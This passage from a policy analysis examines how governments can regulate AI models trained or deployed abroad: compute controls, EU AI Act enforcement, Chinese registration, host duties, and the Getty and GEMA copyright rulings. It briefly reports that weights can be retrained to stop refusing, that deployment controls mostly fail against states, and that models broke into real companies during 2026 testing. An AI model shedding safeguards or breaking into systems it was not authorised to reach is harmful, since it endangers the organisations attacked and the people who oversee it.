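| Z.ai, compute spending | 95% | 5% |
| MiniMax, compute spending | 78% | 22% |
| AI data centres (*AI Sovereignty*) | nearly 70% | just over 30% |
| Anthropic, compute spending in 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Industry projection for 2026 (AlgeriaTech News) | 33% | 67% |
| Reported ratio (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*) | 20% | 80% |

The estimates disagree partly because some measure spending, while others measure energy or data centre capacity. A company's research budget also includes inference run inside the laboratory. The leading developers don't represent the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Nobody has published a reliable split for the rest.

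Final training runs use a much smaller share of compute than any of the figures for training. Epoch AI estimates that they took about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, excluding its video models, which is similar to OpenAI's share. If the same were true of Anthropic, final runs would have used only about 7% of its total compute in 2025, and a permit system for final runs would not have covered the other 93% or so.

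A government could get better figures by asking AI companies for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says leading companies probably track their compute closely, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The main difficulty would be agreeing on how to categorize compute, such as whether running an agent that writes training code counts as research or inference.

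### Chip controls as deployment controls

As more of a model's ability comes from computing power spent while it is in use, a regulator can infer less about what it can do from where it was trained. But heavy inference needs chips too, so a government that controls the chip supply can limit how widely a company serves a model and how much computation the model can use on each request. A rule on chips therefore works as a deployment control, and it can limit the use of even an open-weight model after release, when it is too late to control who has the weights.

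Developers are already short of chips for this purpose. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after launching K3, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones, according to its stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of its total compute bill by Epoch AI's estimate, though the total covers training as well as inference. A company that pays so much to get chips quickly would find it hard to replace any that a government withheld.

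This control is much better at limiting mass use than at stopping a few dangerous tasks. A standard approximation is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so producing 1.6 million tokens takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 would take 14 minutes to do this at the 40% utilisation assumed for training.

A customer just below the remote access rule's limit of 758 H100s could complete about seven million jobs of that length in 90 days, or nearly 80,000 a day. Chips often run less efficiently when they serve users, so the real number could be much lower. Even 8,000 a day would be plenty for a state hacking group, but it would not support a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users. The provider would have to monitor what its customers do to distinguish a hacking group from a research hospital with the same number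 of chips.

A fixed limit on chips also allows more AI use every year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones.

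Hosting inference gives a government some control, but less than hosting a large training site does. *From Barrier to Bridge* predicts that companies will send heavier work to regional hubs, which would be large enough for a regulator to find. But a customer whose job takes several hours may not care which country it runs in. If Norway restricted inference on the Brazilian developer's model, the developer could move one copy at a time to Canada without interrupting the others.

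## Governing deployment, and what escapes it

In a full system of deployment control, the state sets conditions for entering the market, tests the model, orders changes or withdrawal, and fines a provider that refuses. The EU's AI Act provides for all of these steps. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them against providers of general-purpose models.

### Whom the EU's rules cover

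Suppose the Brazilian developer from the earlier example has trained its model in Norway and wants to sell it in Germany. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Where the model was trained does not affect whether Article 2 covers the developer, so the developer would probably have no duties under the Act if it trained the model in Berlin but offered it only in Brazil.

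The Act extends further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools. It covers a foreign company if people in the Union use its system's output, even if the company never offered the system there. For example, a German firm might send job applications to a recruitment agency in São Paulo, which ranks them with an AI tool and returns a shortlist. The agency would have duties under the Act. The clause on output mentions only systems, so it may not cover the developer of the underlying model.

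Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also places no duties on individuals who use AI in their private lives. A foreign army and a hobbyist with a downloaded model are therefore largely outside the Act, and they would be hard to control even if it covered them.

A company can launch a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval, but it has to document the model and inform the businesses that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the company also has to assess and reduce that risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice.

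### Tests, orders and fines

The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises. Its testing powers are unusually broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets testers ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Testers can also make the provider switch off any logs that would record their testing.

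With these powers, officials in Brussels could examine the weights of a model trained in Texas. A government therefore doesn't need authority over the training site to inspect a finished model. The EU would need some other power to watch a training run in progress, or to test a model that the developer never offers in the EU.

The AI Office's dealings with Anthropic show how much the office's authority depends on market entry. Before August, the office had discussed Claude Mythos with Anthropic but had not obtained access to it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the office, told lawmakers that Anthropic would come under its jurisdiction in August if the company wanted to operate in the EU. But some of her officials told Politico that the office was understaffed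 and lacked the authority to deal with a major crisis.

Testing also has limits that better access won't remove. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* compares general-purpose models with tools built for one job. An evaluator can check a tool that predicts loan defaults against loans whose outcomes are known. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble the work people give it. The Commission may be able to show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it is safe in every use.

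Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if a test raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. If the provider offers its own remedy, the Commission can accept it and make it binding.

The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

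Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller companies face a higher maximum in proportion to their size. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

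The size of the fine doesn't depend on how much the provider sells in Europe. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned only €400 million of it in the EU, one maximum fine would exceed its annual sales there. Such a provider might comply, or it might not offer its riskier models in the EU.

Nobody knows yet how the Commission will use these powers. Stanciuc reports that its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic were still at an early stage in December. The Act's research exemption may limit them.

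### Registration in China

China checks services before they launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

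The main concern is what the model tells people. Providers must prevent content that the government considers subversive, as well as discrimination and false information. A 2024 technical standard required providers to ask their models at least 1,000 sampled questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

The Chinese measures define their scope much as the AI Act does. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, wherever they trained the model, and exempt those that develop or use it without offering it to the public. Moonshot would have to register a chatbot for Chinese users whether it had trained the model in Thailand or in China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. Blocking works without a fine or a court case, but only because China already controls its citizens' internet access much more tightly than the EU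 does.

The registration covers a service, not every copy of the model. Once Moonshot published K3's weights, hosts in other countries could offer the model without asking the Chinese regulator. They could also retrain it to answer questions it has to avoid in China.

### When providers stay away

Market rules have already changed what Europeans can use. In 2024 Meta said it would not launch an advanced Llama model in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", DW reported. Around the same time, Apple delayed three AI features there over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

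GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measures how common such decisions are. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to find the likely reason for each delay. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

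GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets mainly to regulation. Most of these involved data protection law, especially the use of personal data in training. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The attributions also rely partly on what companies chose to say publicly, and a company that opposes a law has reason to blame it for a delay.

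The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which was the top-ranked model when its web app was delayed in the EU for 71 days. European programmers could still use it through Anthropic's API from the first day. British users never had to wait for the leading model.

Withholding is even less effective for open-weight models. Meta could discourage European companies from using a Llama model by refusing to launch it in the EU, since companies that used it anyway would risk breaking its licence. But Meta couldn't keep the weights out of Europe once people elsewhere had downloaded them.

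GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. A US order made Anthropic disable Fable and Mythos in June, and GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now hinder European access more than European regulation does. The order was much faster than the EU's ordinary procedure but gave the company less protection. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government had not published the order.

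### Regional limits on a service

A provider that serves only some countries needs to control who can log in, where the model runs, or both. These are separate limits. A German hospital, for example, may be allowed to use an American model but want all its data to stay on machines in the EU.

Ansari found that the large providers already offer location-based controls. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, and some of its customers can choose the region for a project. Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere. Google sets quotas and keeps logs by region. A regulator could require companies to use these existing tools.

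The records generally show which region accepted and routed a request, but they don't prove which chips processed it. An auditor checking whether the hospital's data had stayed in the EU would still have to trust the provider or inspect its systems.

Limits on users are easier to evade, because a customer can give a false location or buy access through someone else. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, yet it has accused Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers. A regional limit can still keep a model out of ordinary commercial use, since a large company can't easily build a public product on access it isn't supposed to have.

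### Duties on hosts

If a government can't reach a model's provider, it can turn to the companies that run the model. Besides the record-keeping and customer checks described earlier, Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers protect models from theft and disable dangerous systems, such as one spreading like a computer worm.

Governments already give other private companies jobs like these. Airlines, for example, have to check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some. But the billing and technical data that hosts already hold can't show whether a developer ran a particular safety test. To verify that, the host would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let the customer prove it ran the test without revealing either.

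The proposal built on an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The remote access rule now requires some hosts to investigate their customers, but its purpose is to keep compute from Chinese companies, and it doesn't cover the safety of the models that customers run.

EU law also has a gap for companies that host another company's model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make requests of a model's provider, defined as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A host that runs K3 under Moonshot's name probably doesn't fit this definition. The AI Act also leaves in place the Digital Services Act's liability rules, under which a hosting company is generally not responsible for customers' illegal material until it knows about the material.

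The Commission could ask Moonshot to withdraw K3, and the company might cooperate if it still wanted European customers or chips. Moonshot could then take down its own service and download page, but every other host would still have the weights. The Commission would need a different legal basis to make those hosts remove them.

### Which controls work against whom

Ansari assessed how many controls on running models are ready for use. Ansari's taxonomy has 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying what a provider reports, and seven for enforcement. They range from counting the tokens in each request to shutting off a customer. Ansari looked for evidence of each in academic papers and in documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of it as it stood on 22 May 2026, and rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale.

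Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already have a commercial basis in production. Two more could be ready within two or three years, two need substantial research, and one is speculative. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

The figure of 15 describes available technology, which is a much weaker claim than 15 working regulations. For example, all four companies count tokens because they bill by the token. A regulator could use the same counts to find unusually heavy users, but would need a way to check that a company hadn't changed them. Ansari also drew the evidence from four large American companies, so it may not apply to a small host running an open-weight model.

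Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would hold up against people trying to defeat it. This depends on their resources and on whether they are users of someone else's service or deployers, who run the model themselves. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
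| High (a state) | 3 | 0 |

The controls work best against an ordinary customer of a cooperative company, which can see the requests, filter the answers and close the account. Most of them fail against a state that runs the model on its own machines, since it doesn't need to report its usage or filter anything. Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate in that case and three partly effective. One of the three is rate limiting, which Ansari includes because a state would still need a commercial platform to operate on a large scale. That rating seems too generous for a state that has downloaded K3, since many governments could buy the few dozen chips needed to run a copy.

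Someone with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model not to refuse dangerous requests. Safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter or an account ban, can still work if the retrained model runs on a supervised platform, but they are lost too if it runs on a private machine.

Deployment control is still useful despite these results, because most people and businesses use models through companies that a government can regulate. Ansari also points out that many countries have no other leverage, since nobody trains large models on their territory. But the users who worry governments most have the best reasons to stop using those companies' services, and stricter rules for those services can encourage them to do so.

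### Defending the targets

Governments can also regulate how people use AI and protect what they might attack. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* recommends rules aimed at uses and their effects. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use carries different risks. A rule that covers the model in every use can be based on little more than its technical features, such as the compute used to train it, and these are poor predictors of any particular harm.

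In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include chip export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on publishing weights.

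They object that nonproliferation is too hard to enforce in practice. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost, already small for a state, keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. They also object in principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of predictions that reasonable people reject. Resilience policies, by contrast, are often worth having even if the predictions are wrong. These policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software makers who want to use AI to find flaws in their own products.

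Open-weight models are a good test of this view. Suppose a criminal group runs K3 on its own chips and uses it to attack hospitals. The provider has already released the model, no host is watching, and the group has no account to close. The police may catch the attackers afterwards, but no deployment rule would have stopped them. A hospital that had repaired the flaws in its systems would be safer whichever model the group used and wherever the group ran it. The same is true if the attacker is a foreign state that refuses to cooperate.

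The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify governments in stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They argue that the best models are only months ahead of what anyone can download, so restricting release gains a few months at most. A longer delay, they say, would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and to keep extending those powers as technology improved.

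They support this with the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers test software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs. They have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The authors admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites.

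Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of the gap is consistent with the measurements of three to ten months described earlier. Training a new model has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, as the chip shortage in China shows, though copying a model does not. They therefore go too far in arguing that AI has no such bottleneck. They accept export controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but don't expect them to keep dangerous abilities away from the public for long.

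A few months may also be worth more than they suggest, because resilience takes time to build. It requires many institutions to act, whereas a single institution can restrict a few companies. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little about it. They also agree that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. The disagreement is therefore mostly about priorities, at least for harms that defenders can prepare for.

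Biological weapons are a harder case because, as Pilz and colleagues warned, there may be no cure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour physical defences such as DNA screening because, they argue, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures would help against attackers who never use AI, but they work only if suppliers take part, so a state with its own laboratories could avoid them, as it could avoid deployment rules.

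The argument is weakest if a model itself becomes difficult to control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected that unreliable systems would fail in minor settings first, and that companies would fix them before giving them more important work. The intrusions of 2026 partly fit this expectation, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the problems during tests and changed their procedures. But by then the models had already broken into real companies.

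The authors also recommend some measures, including releasing open models, that they accept would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but governments could not recall weights that developers had already published.

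## Copyright: rules tied to the place of training in court

Most rules written for AI are too new for courts to have tested them. Copyright law is much older, and training is governed by the copyright law of the country where it takes place. Courts in London and Munich have therefore already had to decide what a country can do about a model trained abroad on protected works.

### Why the place of copying matters

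Copyright is a collection of national rights. A photographer has separate copyrights in Britain, Germany and the United States, and only copying in Britain infringes the British one.

Training involves copying even if the finished model contains no copies. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) describes the steps for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. Before training on these images, the developers had to download and store them on cloud servers. During training, software loaded temporary copies into GPU memory. All this copying happens where the machines are, which may be far from the developer's office.

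Countries have different rules for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* compares them:

| Place of copying | Copying for text and data mining |
|---|---|
| Japan and Singapore | Allowed, including for commercial purposes |
| EU | Allowed for commercial purposes unless the owner opts out |
| UK | Allowed only for non-commercial research |
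| United States | Depends on whether a court finds the particular use "fair" |

Suppose the Brazilian developer from the earlier example wants to train on British photographs without a licence. Doing so in London would probably infringe copyright. The same copying might be lawful in Singapore, and it would produce the same weights.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some images from Getty's websites. It was an English company, so the court had jurisdiction over it. But the academics who developed the first version of Stable Diffusion worked in Germany, and the training ran on Amazon's cloud servers, which Stability said were in the United States. Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its training claim shortly before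 closing submissions in June 2025. It also dropped a copyright claim about the model's output, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

The remaining copyright claim was about imports. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits commercial imports of an "infringing copy" if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a publisher from printing pirated books in a country that allows it and shipping them to London. Getty argued that the rule also covered Stable Diffusion, because users in Britain had downloaded the weights and making those weights in Britain would have required unlawful copying.

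Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, since the Act protects electronic copies and courts should read it in light of new technology. She also accepted that downloading a model could count as importing it. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

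The file sizes support the judge's finding that the model weights never stored Getty's photographs. The full LAION dataset is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion are 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The judge accepted that the weights had changed in response to the photographs, but she distinguished them from the memory chip in an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, which was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's work.

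Getty's barrister warned that companies could avoid British copyright by copying works abroad and importing the resulting models. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to cover a model that is not itself a copy. This answer interprets the 1988 Act and does not settle whether Parliament should close the gap now.

The decision may not protect every model trained abroad. Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise training images and produce near-identical versions of them, but Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any Getty images. A copyright owner who could prove memorisation would have a much better case under the same reasoning.

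Even a complete win on the import claim would have left remote services outside the import rule. Stability also offered its model through DreamStudio, a service running on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio brought no copy of the model into the country, and the judge said that a remote service of this kind could never infringe the rule. Getty's interpretation would therefore have covered open-weight models, which people in Britain may have downloaded millions of times, but not a closed model run on servers in Texas.

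Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks. That claim concerned what users in Britain received, so the place of training made no difference. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) considers this part of the judgment of limited use to copyright owners, though it examines who is responsible for what a model produces.

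The copyright ruling may be overturned on appeal. On 16 December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about what counts as an "infringing copy" and that no court had considered the phrase in relation to an AI model. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns only the import claim. The judge had the December order record that Getty abandoned its training claim, so that nobody could later say a court had decided it. It is still an open question whether unlicensed training inside Britain infringes copyright.

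### The Munich decisions

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court found that a model trained by an American company infringed copyright. GEMA, the society that manages music rights in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text was itself a reproduction. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining covers assembling a dataset but not training a model on it, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025). The exception is therefore narrower than it looks in the table.

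If a model contains a copy of a song's lyrics, storing the model in Germany means storing the lyrics there, wherever the model was trained. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* notes that the court ordered OpenAI to stop keeping the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Moving the servers abroad would not have been enough, because the court treated giving the lyrics to a user as a further reproduction. OpenAI has appealed.

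The British and German decisions are less contradictory than they seem, because in both cases it mattered whether the weights contained the protected work. GEMA showed that they did, while Getty did not try to. By the Munich court's reasoning, a German company hosting someone else's open-weight model could also infringe copyright if the model had memorised protected works. That would give copyright owners a way to act against hosts, on whom the EU's AI Act imposes few obligations.

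The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to the law firm Freshfields, the court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model's parameters in Germany, and making output based on them available in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* adds that Suno must stop offering the model in Germany and faces a 250,000 euro penalty for each breach.

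The Munich court judged the American training under American copyright law and found that the fair use defence did not protect it. It applied German law to the copies in Germany and to the output. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European decision to find that training entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright, which conflates the court that hears a case with the law it applies.

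The place of training therefore still mattered. If Suno had trained its model in Singapore, a court taking the same approach would presumably have had to apply Singapore's more permissive law. Most other copyright owners, including companies like Getty, cannot copy GEMA's strategy. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that only collecting societies can bring claims over foreign training in this way, and only when there is a link to a German case.

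GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the result as confirmation that AI companies need a licence and must pay for the music they use. The finding on American law is narrower. According to PPC Land, the court rejected fair use for a generator whose output reproduces its training material, so a model that never repeats a song might be treated differently. The Munich court will also find it hard to police its order to stop copying in the United States, because it has no inspectors in American data centres.

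### Copyright as a condition of market entry

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect owners' opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that anyone placing such a model on the EU market should meet this duty, regardless of where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

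Getty spent almost two and a half years in litigation before accepting that it could not show the training took place in Britain. Under recital 106, the European Commission only has to establish that the model is on sale in the EU, and can then ask whether the provider's copyright policy was good enough. A developer that wants European customers therefore has to respect opt-outs while it collects data, even in Texas, because a policy written just before launch can't make up for ignoring them during training.

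Critics object that this extends EU law beyond its territory. A European newspaper's opt-out is a right under European law. If American law lets a developer copy the newspaper's website in Texas, the EU is in effect replacing the American rule with its own. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so the European rule could also limit what American customers get. Critics add that the extension appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. Article 53 requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law doesn't apply to copying in Texas, a provider could argue that its policy doesn't have to cover it.

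Defenders reply that the duty comes from selling in Europe, and that a developer can still train as it likes and sell elsewhere. Governments have long set conditions on how imported goods are produced. The EU's 2010 Timber Regulation, for example, banned the sale of illegally harvested wood. But that regulation judged legality by the law of the country where the trees grew, while recital 106 applies the European standard to copying everywhere. The EU can probably impose such a condition on its own market, but the timber precedent doesn't answer the complaint that it is exporting its copyright rules.

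The condition also does less for copyright owners than a successful lawsuit would. It does not make copying in Texas an infringement of European copyright, and fines for breaking the AI Act go to public funds rather than to copyright owners. Compliance is also hard to check, because a model's weights don't include a list of the works it was trained on. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training material, but the summary may not show whether a particular newspaper's opt-out was respected.

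### Britain's options

*AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) concludes from the Getty case that AI companies can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. That is broadly right for the copying done in training, but UK law can still apply to what the model produces in the UK.

TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* finds it ironic that Britain's stricter law prevents copyright owners from suing there over training. Because Britain allows so little commercial data mining, developers train elsewhere. The article suggests that a broader exception would bring training to Britain, where owners could sue. When A&O Shearman compared the national rules, the British government was considering an exception for commercial data mining that would let owners opt out, much like the EU's.

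This would help owners less than the article implies. An exception attracts developers by making most of their copying lawful, so owners could sue mainly over works they had opted out. A developer planning to ignore the opt-outs would still have good reason to train abroad. Parliament could instead widen the definition of an infringing copy to include a model whose training involved unlicensed copying. That would have given Getty its import claim, but it would not have covered DreamStudio or any other service hosted abroad. A condition of sale like the EU's could cover both imported models and those hosted abroad, but it would raise the same dispute over territory.

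### How far the lesson carries

Copyright law applies to what a developer did during training, while safety rules mostly apply to what the finished model can do. If one developer in London and another in Singapore produced identical weights, only the London developer might have broken copyright law, but both models would be equally good at writing malicious software. A British regulator could test either model on arrival without knowing where it was trained. Getty's difficulties are therefore weak evidence that governments can't regulate the safety of models trained abroad.

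A company that builds on someone else's model is in a similar position. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it. A British hospital that adapts a downloaded model can test whether it gives dangerous advice, but probably can't find out whether the developer paid for the textbooks used to train it.

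The comparison with copyright is closer for safety duties that apply during development, such as getting a permit for a training run, guarding the weights or isolating a test from the internet. If a national law imposes these duties only within its own territory, a developer can avoid them by using machines in another country, which is the weakness Getty discovered. The regulator would also need to know where the work was done. Getty had court-ordered disclosure and witnesses to question, while outsiders trying to find out where Moonshot trained Kimi K3 have had to rely on leaks and traces in the weights.

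A government could copy recital 106 and open its market only to developers that had met its safety duties, wherever they trained their models. This would work less well for safety than for copyright, because copyright owners mostly want payment from companies that have products to sell and need customers. A model can do serious damage without ever going on sale, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 showed, and its developer may have no plans to enter that government's market.
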